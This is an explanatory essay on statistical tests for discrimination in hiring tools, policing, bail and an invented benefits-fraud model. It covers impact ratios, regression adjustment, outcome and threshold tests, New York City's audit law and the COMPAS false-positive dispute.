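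A public employment agency in Barcelona shows a similar pattern for gender. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from searches in which staff used a commercial platform to draw up shortlists. Men and women did equally well overall, but women's impact ratio for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs was 0.786. The gap is statistically significant, but the ratio only just fails the four-fifths rule, and an auditor who divides the data by salary, sector, age and education will find some failures by chance. The agency's data also lacked candidates' skills, qualifications and work experience, so the audit could not show whether the men and women in those searches were equally suitable.

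### What the position-by-position results establish

The pymetrics results show that many models recommended Black applicants at much lower rates than others who applied for the same job. Some of this evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, since they could not count applicants who left the question blank or test positions with too few answers. But the missing answers could also distort the ratio at any one position. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a job, and 40 in each group state their race. Among those who do, the tool recommends 16 Black and 24 White applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If it also recommends 36 of the 60 Black applicants and 30 of the 60 White applicants who did not answer, the true rates are 52% and 54%, which are nearly equal.

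People also choose where to apply. An employer that advertises widely to Black job seekers may attract more Black applicants with little relevant experience, which may lower the selection rate for Black applicants even though the employer has done nothing to exclude them. An auditor could remove this effect by scoring the same people for every job. The researchers did something similar when they ran the stored game results of 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 models to see whether anyone would be rejected by all of them. Even the least successful applicant received recommendations from 52 models. The same method could compare racial groups, but it would need a larger sample, because at the proportions in the full data only about 34 of the 939 would have reported being Black.

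Comparing people within a job is itself an adjustment, and it can hide unequal treatment. Galdón-Clavell cites research in which women saw fewer online adverts for high-paying jobs than men did. If adverts steer women away from well-paid jobs, an audit that compares men and women only within each job will miss that effect.

The largest gap in the evidence is still the lack of a measure of job performance. If the groups differ on average in a trait the job requires, a useful test could produce the same impact ratio as a useless one.

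American law deals with this question in stages. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* explains that a plaintiff in a disparate impact case must first show that a practice produces a disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win only by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need. Bommasani and colleagues provide evidence for the first stage only, because they had no measure of business need and could not tell whether pymetrics had a better model available. They also note that a 2025 executive order has brought disparate impact liability under scrutiny, with unclear consequences.

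An employer can lose such a case without anyone showing that an applicant's race changed a score. Selection rates cannot establish that, because it is a causal claim about how the model treats an individual. The games do not openly reveal race, so the gaps probably arise because groups play differently on average. The Stanford HAI summary goes further than the paper when it states that the tool "discriminated" against Black and Asian applicants and that such tools "increase racial bias". The data cannot establish an increase because they do not show how these employers would have screened applicants without the tool.

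### Adjusting for too little and for too much

Researchers usually use regression to separate bias from differences in qualifications. It estimates how much more often one group receives a decision than another when other recorded factors are equal. The result depends on which factors the researcher includes.

*Omitted-variable bias* arises when the regression leaves out a relevant factor that differs between groups. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that considers payment history. If payment history differs by race and the auditor has no record of it, a fair lender can appear to discriminate.

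*Included-variable bias* is the opposite error, in which the regression adjusts for something that does not justify the decision and so hides part of the disparity. The legal scholar Ian Ayres illustrated it with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the plaintiffs challenged a high school diploma requirement. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 White employees and 200 of 1,000 Black employees have a diploma, and that the company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else. It promotes 300 White employees and 100 Black employees, but a regression that adjusts for diplomas finds no gap, because it removes the effect of the requirement being challenged.

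The same mistake can hide deliberate discrimination. Some American banks used to refuse mortgages in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, a practice known as redlining. An audit that compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would miss this, because the banks were using neighbourhood to discriminate.

Auditors often can't tell in advance whether a factor belongs in the regression. An applicant's postcode, for example, may help predict the risk of a loan but may also stand in for race, so leaving it out risks omitted-variable bias and including it risks included-variable bias. Ayres proposed including such factors but capping the weight of each, though any particular cap is hard to justify.

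Adjusting for the pymetrics score would be an extreme case of included-variable bias. Two people with the same score always receive the same recommendation, so a regression that adjusted for the score would find no racial gap even if the games had nothing to do with the job.

### Adjusting only for risk

Jung and colleagues proposed *risk-adjusted regression*, which adjusts for each factor only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome the decision is about. The method suits decisions with a clear, measurable purpose. They applied it to frisks by New York police, which are supposed to find weapons.

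The researcher begins by estimating each person's risk from everything on record, including race. For a frisk, this is the probability that an officer would find a weapon:

risk = Pr(weapon found if frisked | recorded facts, race).

The researcher then compares groups while adjusting for that single number:

log-odds of a frisk = group term + g(risk),

where g is a curve that describes how frisk rates rise with risk. If the group term for Black pedestrians is above zero, officers frisk them more often than White pedestrians who are equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The last step tests how far the result could change if officers had acted on relevant facts that nobody recorded.

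The data covered 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

| Comparison with White pedestrians | Odds of a frisk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | About 1.7 times |
| Adjusted for all recorded factors | About 1.2 times |
| Adjusted for estimated risk only | About 2 times |

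Adjusting for everything in the records made the disparity look small because the records included factors such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some groups than others even though they were poor predictors of a weapon. Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because the White pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of the Black pedestrians and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians they stopped).

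To test whether unrecorded facts could explain the disparities, the researchers assumed a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They had reason to think this allowance was large enough, because it easily covered the error caused by deleting 20 recorded factors from simulated data. The disparities in the real data remained after they made this allowance.

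This test measures unjustified disparity, not whether race influenced an officer. Jung and colleagues showed the difference with a simulated population in which the chance of a frisk did not explicitly depend on race. When they adjusted for all recorded factors, they correctly found roughly equal treatment. When they adjusted for risk, they also correctly found that Black and Hispanic pedestrians had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of a frisk, because the simulated officers responded to things that had little to do with weapons. An auditor therefore has to decide which of these questions to ask before deciding what to adjust for.

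The method assumes that risk is the only good reason for a frisk, but police might argue that frisks are more useful in high-crime areas. When the researchers also adjusted for location, the figure for Black pedestrians stayed at about 2 and the figure for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6. However, adjusting for such factors can reintroduce included-variable bias. A single average can also hide differences between risk levels. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the reverse was true among high-risk people.

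### How the disputed base rate returns

A researcher can observe whether someone had a weapon only if an officer frisked them. Jung and colleagues therefore estimate risk from people whom officers frisked and apply the estimates to everyone else. People can disagree about base rates again at this step.

In the invented benefits system, the two accounts differ on 500 unflagged claims in group A. If the model is biased, these are medium-risk claims, and 125 of them are wrongful. If the model is even-handed, they are low-risk claims, and only 10 are wrongful. Suppose they look exactly like the 400 medium-risk claims the model flagged in A in the auditor's data. Investigators confirmed 100 of those 400 as wrongful, so risk-adjusted regression would give all 900 claims a risk of 25%. The auditor would then find that the model flags 44% of such claims in A and 100% in B, which looks like clear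 bias against B.

The operator could reply that the model used information missing from the auditor's data, and that only 10 of the 500 claims (2%) are wrongful. According to the sensitivity test, this could be true only if the missing information multiplied the odds of a wrongful claim by at least 16. If it could at most triple them, at least 50 of the claims would be wrongful. This makes the reply harder to believe, but someone still has to decide how large a multiple is plausible.

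Giving the auditor all of the model's inputs would remove the hidden information, but the auditor still couldn't match flagged and unflagged claims within a group. Human officials often treat similar cases differently, so a researcher can find flagged and unflagged people who look alike. A model with a fixed threshold gives identical inputs the same result, so no unflagged claim in A has an identical flagged claim in A. If the model uses group membership, the best match may be a flagged claim in B with the same facts. Using that match assumes that the same facts imply the same risk in both groups, which may be exactly what the parties dispute. It would be better to investigate a random 100 of the 500 claims. On average, the investigators would find 25 wrongful claims if the model is biased and 2 if it is even-handed.

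Any errors in the recorded outcomes also carry over into the risk estimates. If investigators wrongly recorded some claims in B as fraudulent, the auditor would overestimate the risk there, and adjusting for it would make the extra flags look justified. A finding of fraud depends more on judgement than a record that a weapon was found, so it is easier to get wrong.

Jung and colleagues include group membership in the risk estimate because leaving it out can make the estimates less accurate. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so an estimate that ignored sex would overstate women's risk. Anyone who objects to holding a group's average against an individual will object to including group membership, even if it makes the estimates more accurate.

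The method is even harder to apply to hiring. An auditor of pymetrics would need to know how well people performed in each job, and employers can observe this only for those they hired.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate selection rates, or scoring rates for tools that produce scores, and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit that includes the number of people whose category is unknown.

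The required calculation does not adjust for qualifications or risk, and it does not have to separate jobs. An employer may use data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, even if they hire for different types of position, as long as the employer has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to pool all the data. An audit that pooled the pymetrics data this way would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and miss the gaps at individual positions.

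Auditors may not infer race for people who did not state it, but they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city sets no standard for statistical significance. The law does not require an employer to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Employers have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law covers a tool only if it is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or if the employer uses it to overrule other conclusions. Companies judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. The high pass rate may partly reflect which employers chose to publish.

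In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the two years to June 2025. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misdirected 75% of them. The city department that enforces the law agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

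The department has since gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's November advice to clients. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and tells companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

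## Comparing how decisions turn out

Selection rates and flag rates are hard to interpret when people disagree about how risky or able the members of each group were. The economist Gary Becker suggested looking instead at what happens after the decision. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than White applicants, the Black applicants it approves should repay more often than the White applicants it approves. An auditor can check this by comparing repayment rates among borrowers only. A police search or a fraud flag burdens the person who receives it, so the warning sign is a low hit rate. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

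### What the outcome test assumes

The outcome test seems to need no base rate. Suppose 10% of drivers in one group carry contraband and 5% in another. Officers who apply the same standard to everyone will search more people in the first group, but on Becker's reasoning their searches should succeed equally often in both groups. The auditor also doesn't need to know what the officers saw, so the test avoids the omitted-variable bias that affects regression.

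For this comparison to work, the decision must have a single purpose, and the records must measure success equally well in each group. Officials must estimate each person's risk as well as they can and act whenever it passes a threshold. Discrimination then means using different thresholds for different groups. The average success rate among the people selected must also reflect the threshold, and most of the method's problems come from this last assumption.

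The definition of discrimination is also narrow. It does not cover an officer who uses race to estimate risk and then applies one threshold to everybody, even though American law forbids police to use race this way except in limited circumstances, such as when a specific suspect description includes it.

### Why average outcomes can mislead

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose White drivers come in two types that officers can easily tell apart, with a 1% and a 75% chance of carrying contraband. Black drivers also come in two types, with chances of 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Their searches succeed 75% of the time with White drivers and 50% of the time with Black drivers, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate a double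 standard.

The hit rates would be the same if officers had a double standard and searched White drivers only above a 60% risk but Black drivers above 10%. No driver in the example is close to the threshold, so the hit rates give almost no information about where it is. A person whose risk just reaches the threshold is *marginal*. People well past it are *infra-marginal*, and they affect the average outcome without showing what standard officials applied. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and collecting more search records would not solve it.

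The invented benefits system has the same problem. Even if the model is even-handed and applies one threshold to both groups, its hit rate is 40% in A and 35% in B. Medium-risk claims make up 60% of the flags in B but only 40% in A, which lowers B's average.

### If drivers respond to the police

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, argued that infra-marginality disappears if drivers take the risk of a search into account. In their model, a driver who carries drugs gains u if the police do not search the car and loses j if they do. If the police search with probability γ, the expected gain from carrying is

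(1 − γ)u − γj.

If this were positive for some type of driver, all drivers of that type would carry drugs, the police would search every one of them, and carrying would stop being worthwhile. If it were negative, none of them would carry, the police would leave them alone, and carrying would become attractive again. The situation settles where the expected gain is zero, which means

γ = u / (u + j).

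A type that stands to lose nine times what it could gain faces a 10% chance of a search, while one that stands to lose four times what it could gain faces a 20% chance.

Unprejudiced police search any driver whose chance of carrying contraband is high enough to justify a search. If one type of driver were more likely to carry it than another, police would search that type more until its members carried less. In equilibrium every type of driver has the same hit rate, so the average outcome equals the marginal one. Police may still search one group much more often than another without being prejudiced, but a difference in hit rates means prejudice.

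The researchers applied this test to 1,590 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999, which the state police had to record after a lawsuit over racial profiling. Black drivers were 63% of those searched but only 18% of motorists, according to an earlier study. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of White drivers, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the figures were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. Police found drugs in only 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers, though there were just 97 of these searches. In the journal version, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) added that the conclusion would change if police cared only about large finds.

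The conclusion also depended on which roads were included. Interstate 95 accounted for about a third of the searches that Maryland's police had to record, and *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) repeated the analysis with all of them.

| Searches by Maryland State Police | White hit rate | Black hit rate | Hispanic hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 95, 1995–99 (original study) | 32% | 34% | 11% |
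| All of Maryland, 1995–99 | 35% | 29% | 10% |
| Interstate 95, 1995–2006 | 28% | 26% | 8% |
| Rest of Maryland, 1995–2006 | 41% | 29% | 10% |

Across the whole state, searches of Black drivers succeeded significantly less often than searches of White drivers, which in this model implies prejudice. Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour on the road the lawsuit was about. Differences between places explained about a fifth of the gap between Black and White drivers. An outcome test needs no reference population, but it can still give the wrong answer if the auditor collects the wrong set of decisions.

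Critics object that the equilibrium model requires every driver to know the chance of a search. Benefit claimants are even less likely to know how a secret model will score them. A more basic difficulty for AI systems is that all drivers in this equilibrium are equally likely to be guilty, which leaves nothing to predict. If a model can usefully rank people by risk, as the invented one does, the equilibrium does not hold and hit rates can differ without any double standard.

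### Comparing officers with one another

Anwar and Fang proposed a test in 2006 that compares officers of different races. Suppose White officers search 5% of the White drivers they stop and 8% of the Black drivers, while Black officers search 7% of White drivers and 6% of Black drivers. White officers then search Black drivers at a higher rate than Black officers do, and White drivers at a lower rate. A greater general tendency to search can't explain this pattern, because it would raise White officers' search rates for both races. If both sets of officers stop similar people, at least one set must be treating drivers differently because of race. The same reasoning applies to hit rates.

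This avoids infra-marginality in some cases, since it never compares White drivers directly with Black drivers. But it cannot show which officers are prejudiced and, like Ridgeway's comparison of officers in New York, it misses a bias that all officers share. Both methods are also little help in auditing a single model. A department could compare its model with an older version or a rival product, but if developers trained both on the same case files, both may have the same bias.

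### Estimating the thresholds themselves

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the thresholds directly. Their *threshold test* assumes that each stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, that these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a bell-like or skewed curve), and that officers search every driver above a threshold, which may differ by race and by police department. They then computed the curves and thresholds that best reproduce the recorded search rates and hit rates.

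They used 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for White and Black drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for White drivers is about twice as high. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and found contraband in 16% of those searches, compared with 2% and 13% for White drivers. Under the outcome test, these hit rates would suggest bias against White drivers, but the threshold test estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for White drivers (9%). The researchers' explanation is that some Black drivers were very obvious cases. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead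 to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches find contraband 52% of the time. These searches would raise the average hit rate even if officers also searched many Black drivers on thin evidence.

The data do not contain enough information to determine the thresholds. Each race in each department has three unknowns: the average risk, how much risk varies between drivers, and the threshold. The records supply only a search rate and a hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed figures. The researchers cut the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average risk and the variation in risk each combine one effect for race with one for the department.

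Their paper shows why such assumptions matter. In an invented example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would mean bias against red drivers. If risk varies more among blue drivers, the figures fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well, which would mean bias against blue drivers. The North Carolina results held up when the researchers tried broader starting assumptions and let thresholds vary from stop to stop. However, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) objects that the test's results come partly from prior assumptions and the structure of the model. Goel, one of the test's inventors, has since made the same point with Gaebler in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (2025),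 which describes the method as sensitive to the exact form of the model.

### Looking only at borderline cases

Researchers can avoid the problem of infra-marginality if they can compare marginal people directly. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, did this with American judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The marginal defendants are those whom only a lenient judge would release.

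Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 White and 1,000 Black defendants. Misconduct means committing a crime or missing a court date after release.

| Defendants | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Misconduct among the extra 100 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Releases 600, of whom 120 misbehave | Releases 700, of whom 150 misbehave | 30% |
| Black | Releases 500, of whom 110 misbehave | Releases 600, of whom 130 misbehave | 20% |

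Among everyone the strict judge released, Black defendants misbehaved slightly more often (22% against 20%). Among the borderline defendants, White defendants misbehaved more often, so the judges were accepting greater risks with them. Arnold and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in real bail decisions and interpreted it as bias against Black defendants. The calculation requires defendants to be assigned to judges at random. In its simplest form, it also requires the lenient judge to release everyone the strict judge would, which may not hold because real judges may disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how much danger to accept.

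Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy challenged the interpretation in a 2020 working paper. They call a judge biased only if the judge applies different standards to White and Black defendants who are otherwise identical. Suppose a judge, regardless of race, releases people charged with drug offences if their risk of misconduct is at most 20%, and everyone else if it is at most 30%. If 80% of borderline Black defendants and 20% of borderline White defendants face drug charges, the misconduct rates at the margin will be 22% and 28%. The marginal outcome test would indicate bias against Black defendants, although race does not affect the standard for any charge. Canay and colleagues concluded that the test is generally uninformative about bias in their sense unless the judge's standard depends on nothing except race.

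Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) defend a broader definition of bias in their reply, *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*. A judge who is hostile to Black people might, for example, set a stricter standard for everyone from a mostly Black postcode whose residents are no riskier than others. Canay and colleagues' definition would miss this bias, just as adjusting for neighbourhood hides redlining. Arnold and colleagues also object that this definition requires a difference for every kind of defendant, so a judge who was fair to a few Black defendants and biased against all the others would not count as biased.

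Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, accepts that the definitions differ and examines what the test can show without assuming much about how judges think. If marginal outcomes differ by race, the judge cannot be ranking defendants purely by an accurate estimate of misconduct risk, whatever information that estimate used. Hull calls any departure from such a ranking racial bias. It could come from hostility, false beliefs about a group, or the pursuit of another aim, as with the judge who is stricter about drug charges. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper also includes systematic mistakes. Hull argues that the narrower definition is hard to apply because the same decisions can count as biased or unbiased depending on which facts one assumes the judge weighed.

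On Hull's account, a gap at the margin is evidence of a fault in the decisions, but it does not identify race as the cause. Passing the test is even less informative, because a judge who accurately predicts risk partly from a defendant's race will pass, and so may officials who hardly predict anything. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found that Texas troopers searched Black and Hispanic motorists more than twice as often as White motorists, with no greater chance of finding contraband. Hull points out that these searches pass the marginal outcome test. Troopers appear to have chosen drivers almost at random, but searched minority drivers at a higher rate. Feigenberg and Miller calculated that troopers could have searched every group at the same rate and found more contraband with the same total number of searches.

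### Combining the two simple tests

Gaebler and Goel's *robust outcome test* needs only each group's decision rate and success rate. It finds discrimination only when the benchmark test and the outcome test both indicate it. This happens in lending when a group is approved for loans less often but repays them more often, and in policing when officers search a group more often but find contraband less often.

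They proved that this rule is reliable under one main condition. Let R be the probability that an applicant will repay, given everything the lender knows, and suppose the lender approves members of group g when R is at least t_g. Write D = 1 for an approved loan and Y = 1 for a repaid one. The theorem assumes that Pr(G = 1 | R = r), the share of applicants at risk level r who belong to group 1, either never falls or never rises as r increases. Then if

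0 < Pr(D = 1 | G = 1) < Pr(D = 1 | G = 0)

and

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) > Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 0),

the lender must be holding group 1 to a higher threshold, so t₁ > t₀. This basic version also assumes that both groups include people at every level of risk. A more general version drops that requirement and allows for officials who apply their thresholds inconsistently, provided they respond to risk in a similar way in both groups.

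The condition on group shares is equivalent to the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of the applicants who have a 20% chance of repaying, 45% of those who have a 50% chance, and 30% of those who have an 80% chance. Group 1's share falls steadily as the chance of repaying rises, so these figures satisfy the condition. Shares of 60%, 30% and 60% would violate it, because group 1 would be concentrated at both extremes. Gaebler and Goel expect the condition to hold when members of each group are about equally hard to judge.

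Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* proves the result by ruling out the alternatives. Under the condition, if both groups face the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate of repayment is approved at least as often and repays at least as often. So if one group is approved less often but repays more often, the two groups cannot face the same threshold. A more lenient threshold for that group cannot explain the difference either, because it could only raise the group's approval rate or lower its repayment rate. The group must therefore face a higher threshold. The auditor does not need to know which group has the higher base rate, which is a great advantage when the parties disagree about it.

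The test can fail if one group is easier to judge than the other. In the researchers' example, a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Risk varies more widely in the blue group than in the red group. The lender approves 50% of red applicants and 38% of blue applicants, and 62% of red borrowers and 67% of blue borrowers repay. Comparing either approval rates or repayment rates would suggest discrimination against the blue group, although the lender applies the same threshold to everyone.

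Gaebler and Goel checked whether the condition held in data on online loans, reoffending, police frisks in New York and law students' bar exam results. It held approximately in all four, though they had to estimate risk from incomplete information. For example, they knew about repayment only for people who had received loans. They then used the estimated risks to simulate decisions at many combinations of thresholds. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it almost always identified the right group. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or indicated bias against the group that the simulated officials favoured. But the robust test was often inconclusive. When base rates differed greatly, it could detect only severe double standards, because the group with the higher base rate tended to have both the higher decision rate and the higher success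 rate.

Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to officers' decisions about whom to search, using 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test indicated bias against White people, compared with Black people, in about a third of agencies. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research and treat it as a sign that the ordinary test is unreliable. That argument is partly circular, so the simulations, in which the true thresholds are known, are better evidence.

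They could not check the condition in California because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. The condition could plausibly fail. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent minority members who expect discrimination may act nervously around police, which would make them harder to distinguish from guilty people. In their example with red and blue drivers, such a difference made both simple tests point to the wrong group. The difference would have to be large to make the robust test wrong in so many agencies, but the California data cannot rule that out.

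When the two simple tests disagree, the robust test is inconclusive, which does not rule out bias. In North Carolina, the two tests agreed on bias against Black drivers in 57 departments and against White drivers in one, and disagreed in the other 42, including Raleigh. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) adapted the test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its rejected submissions as well as its accepted ones. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those without an author from a leading institution had acceptance rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than others with the same reviewer scores. If organisers had held these papers to a higher standard, the accepted ones should later have received more citations than the other accepted papers, but they received fewer.

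Ibrahim and colleagues caution that this does not show fair treatment. Prestige may itself attract citations. The acceptance gap was 3.4 points among papers that had appeared online before the decision, when organisers could find out who wrote them, and 0.2 points among the rest. Organisers may have inferred quality from a famous institution. An outcome test can miss this if the inference is accurate, even though anonymous review exists to prevent it.

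### The benefits system under the robust test

In the invented benefits system, B has more flags and a lower hit rate, so the robust test indicates that the model applies a lower threshold to B, provided the condition holds. The gap in hit rates would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (z is about 2.5).

But the even-handed account fits the same figures with a single threshold, so the condition must fail in that account. B's share of the claims at each risk level shows how it fails.

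| Even-handed account | Claims in A | Claims in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9,000 | 8,500 | 49% |
| Medium risk | 400 | 900 | 69% |
| High risk | 600 | 600 | 50% |

The share rises and then falls. In the biased account the two groups are identical, so B's share is 50% at every level and the condition holds. If claims come in these three kinds and the model flags every high-risk claim and no low-risk ones, the condition can hold exactly only if A has 900 medium-risk claims, as in the biased account. The assumption therefore determines how many risky claims in A the model missed, which is the fact the parties dispute.

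The operator can no longer defend the model just by saying that B has a higher base rate, because the theorem already accounts for that. The operator must instead argue that claims in A are easier to sort, with fewer borderline cases. That could be true if the department held fuller records on people in A, and an auditor could look for evidence of it.

The same calculation applies to the real Universal Credit model. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 much more often than people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests much less often. If a refusal is a reliable sign of fraud and the condition holds, the model applied a lower threshold to older people. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but the difference in refusal rates was very small, and unless it is more than chance, the result is inconclusive.

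### When the decision-maker is a model

A model with only one cutoff in its code can still have different thresholds for different groups, because the cutoff applies to the score and the outcome test is about actual risk. A score is *calibrated* if it matches actual risk, so that 20% of claims with a score of 0.20 turn out to be wrongful. If the scores are too high for one group, a single cutoff on the score amounts to a lower threshold of actual risk for that group.

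An auditor with access to scores can test for this without the random assignment that the bail study required, by comparing hit rates among people who scored just above the cutoff. Hull shows that, for a decision based on a score with cutoff c, the marginal outcome test measures

Pr(wrongful | score = c, group A) − Pr(wrongful | score = c, group B),

which is the difference in calibration at the cutoff.

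Such a gap can arise in a model that has no information about group membership. Suppose 500 claimants in each group have recently changed address. In A, 150 of these claims are wrongful (30%). In B, where many people do seasonal work and move often, 50 are (10%). A model that uses the change of address but not the group learns the average, so it gives all 1,000 claims a score of 0.20. If the cutoff is 0.18, it flags them all. The auditor would find that 30% of these flags are correct in A and 10% in B. The model treats people in B more harshly than their risk warrants, but changing a claimant's recorded group would not change the score, because group is not one of the model's inputs.

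Gaebler and Goel count this as discrimination under their definition but note that it may be unintentional. They add that outcome tests cannot show whether discrimination is deliberate or accidental. In law, deliberate discrimination might be disparate treatment, and accidental discrimination might be disparate impact.

Suppose the developers fix the problem by adding group membership as an input. The model now gives claims with a change of address a score of 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B, so it flags all 500 in A and none in B. Its scores are calibrated, and it passes the test at the cutoff, which the model that ignored group membership failed. But two people with identical claims now get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Comparing outcomes at the cutoff therefore cannot show whether group membership affected a decision.

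The comparison also needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 30% and 20%, an auditor needs about 290 flagged claims near the cutoff from each group. If there are too few, the auditor has to include claims with higher scores, which gradually reintroduces infra-marginality.

Even with enough data, the test may miss the bias it is meant to find. In both groups of the invented system, the least risky claims that the model flags are medium-risk, and a quarter of them are wrongful. An auditor would therefore find no gap between the groups just above the cutoff, whichever account is true. The two accounts differ only over 500 unflagged claims in A, so the auditor would still have to ask investigators to check some of those.

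## Comparing people with the same true outcome

An outcome test starts with the people a system selected and looks at what happened to them. An auditor can also start with people who have the same true outcome and compare how the system treated them. Many people would say that an honest claimant in one group should be no more likely to be investigated than an honest claimant in another. To check this, the auditor needs the true outcomes of people the system did not select, which records often omit.

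The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without that outcome whom it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrongful, and a model flags 60 of those and 90 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 60%, its false positive rate is 10% (90 of 900), and its hit rate is 40% (60 of 150).

### The COMPAS dispute

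These rates became well known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It treats any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

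| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored above 4, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored 4 or below, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those scored above 4 (hit rate) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high score meant much the same for both groups, as the similar hit rates suggest. Other researchers found that the tool was also calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest.

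Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two sets of figures are connected. Let p be a group's base rate, h the hit rate and t the true positive rate. Out of N people, the system correctly flags tpN. If a share h of all flags are correct, it must also make tpN(1 − h)/h incorrect flags. Dividing these by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

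false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − h) / h] × t.

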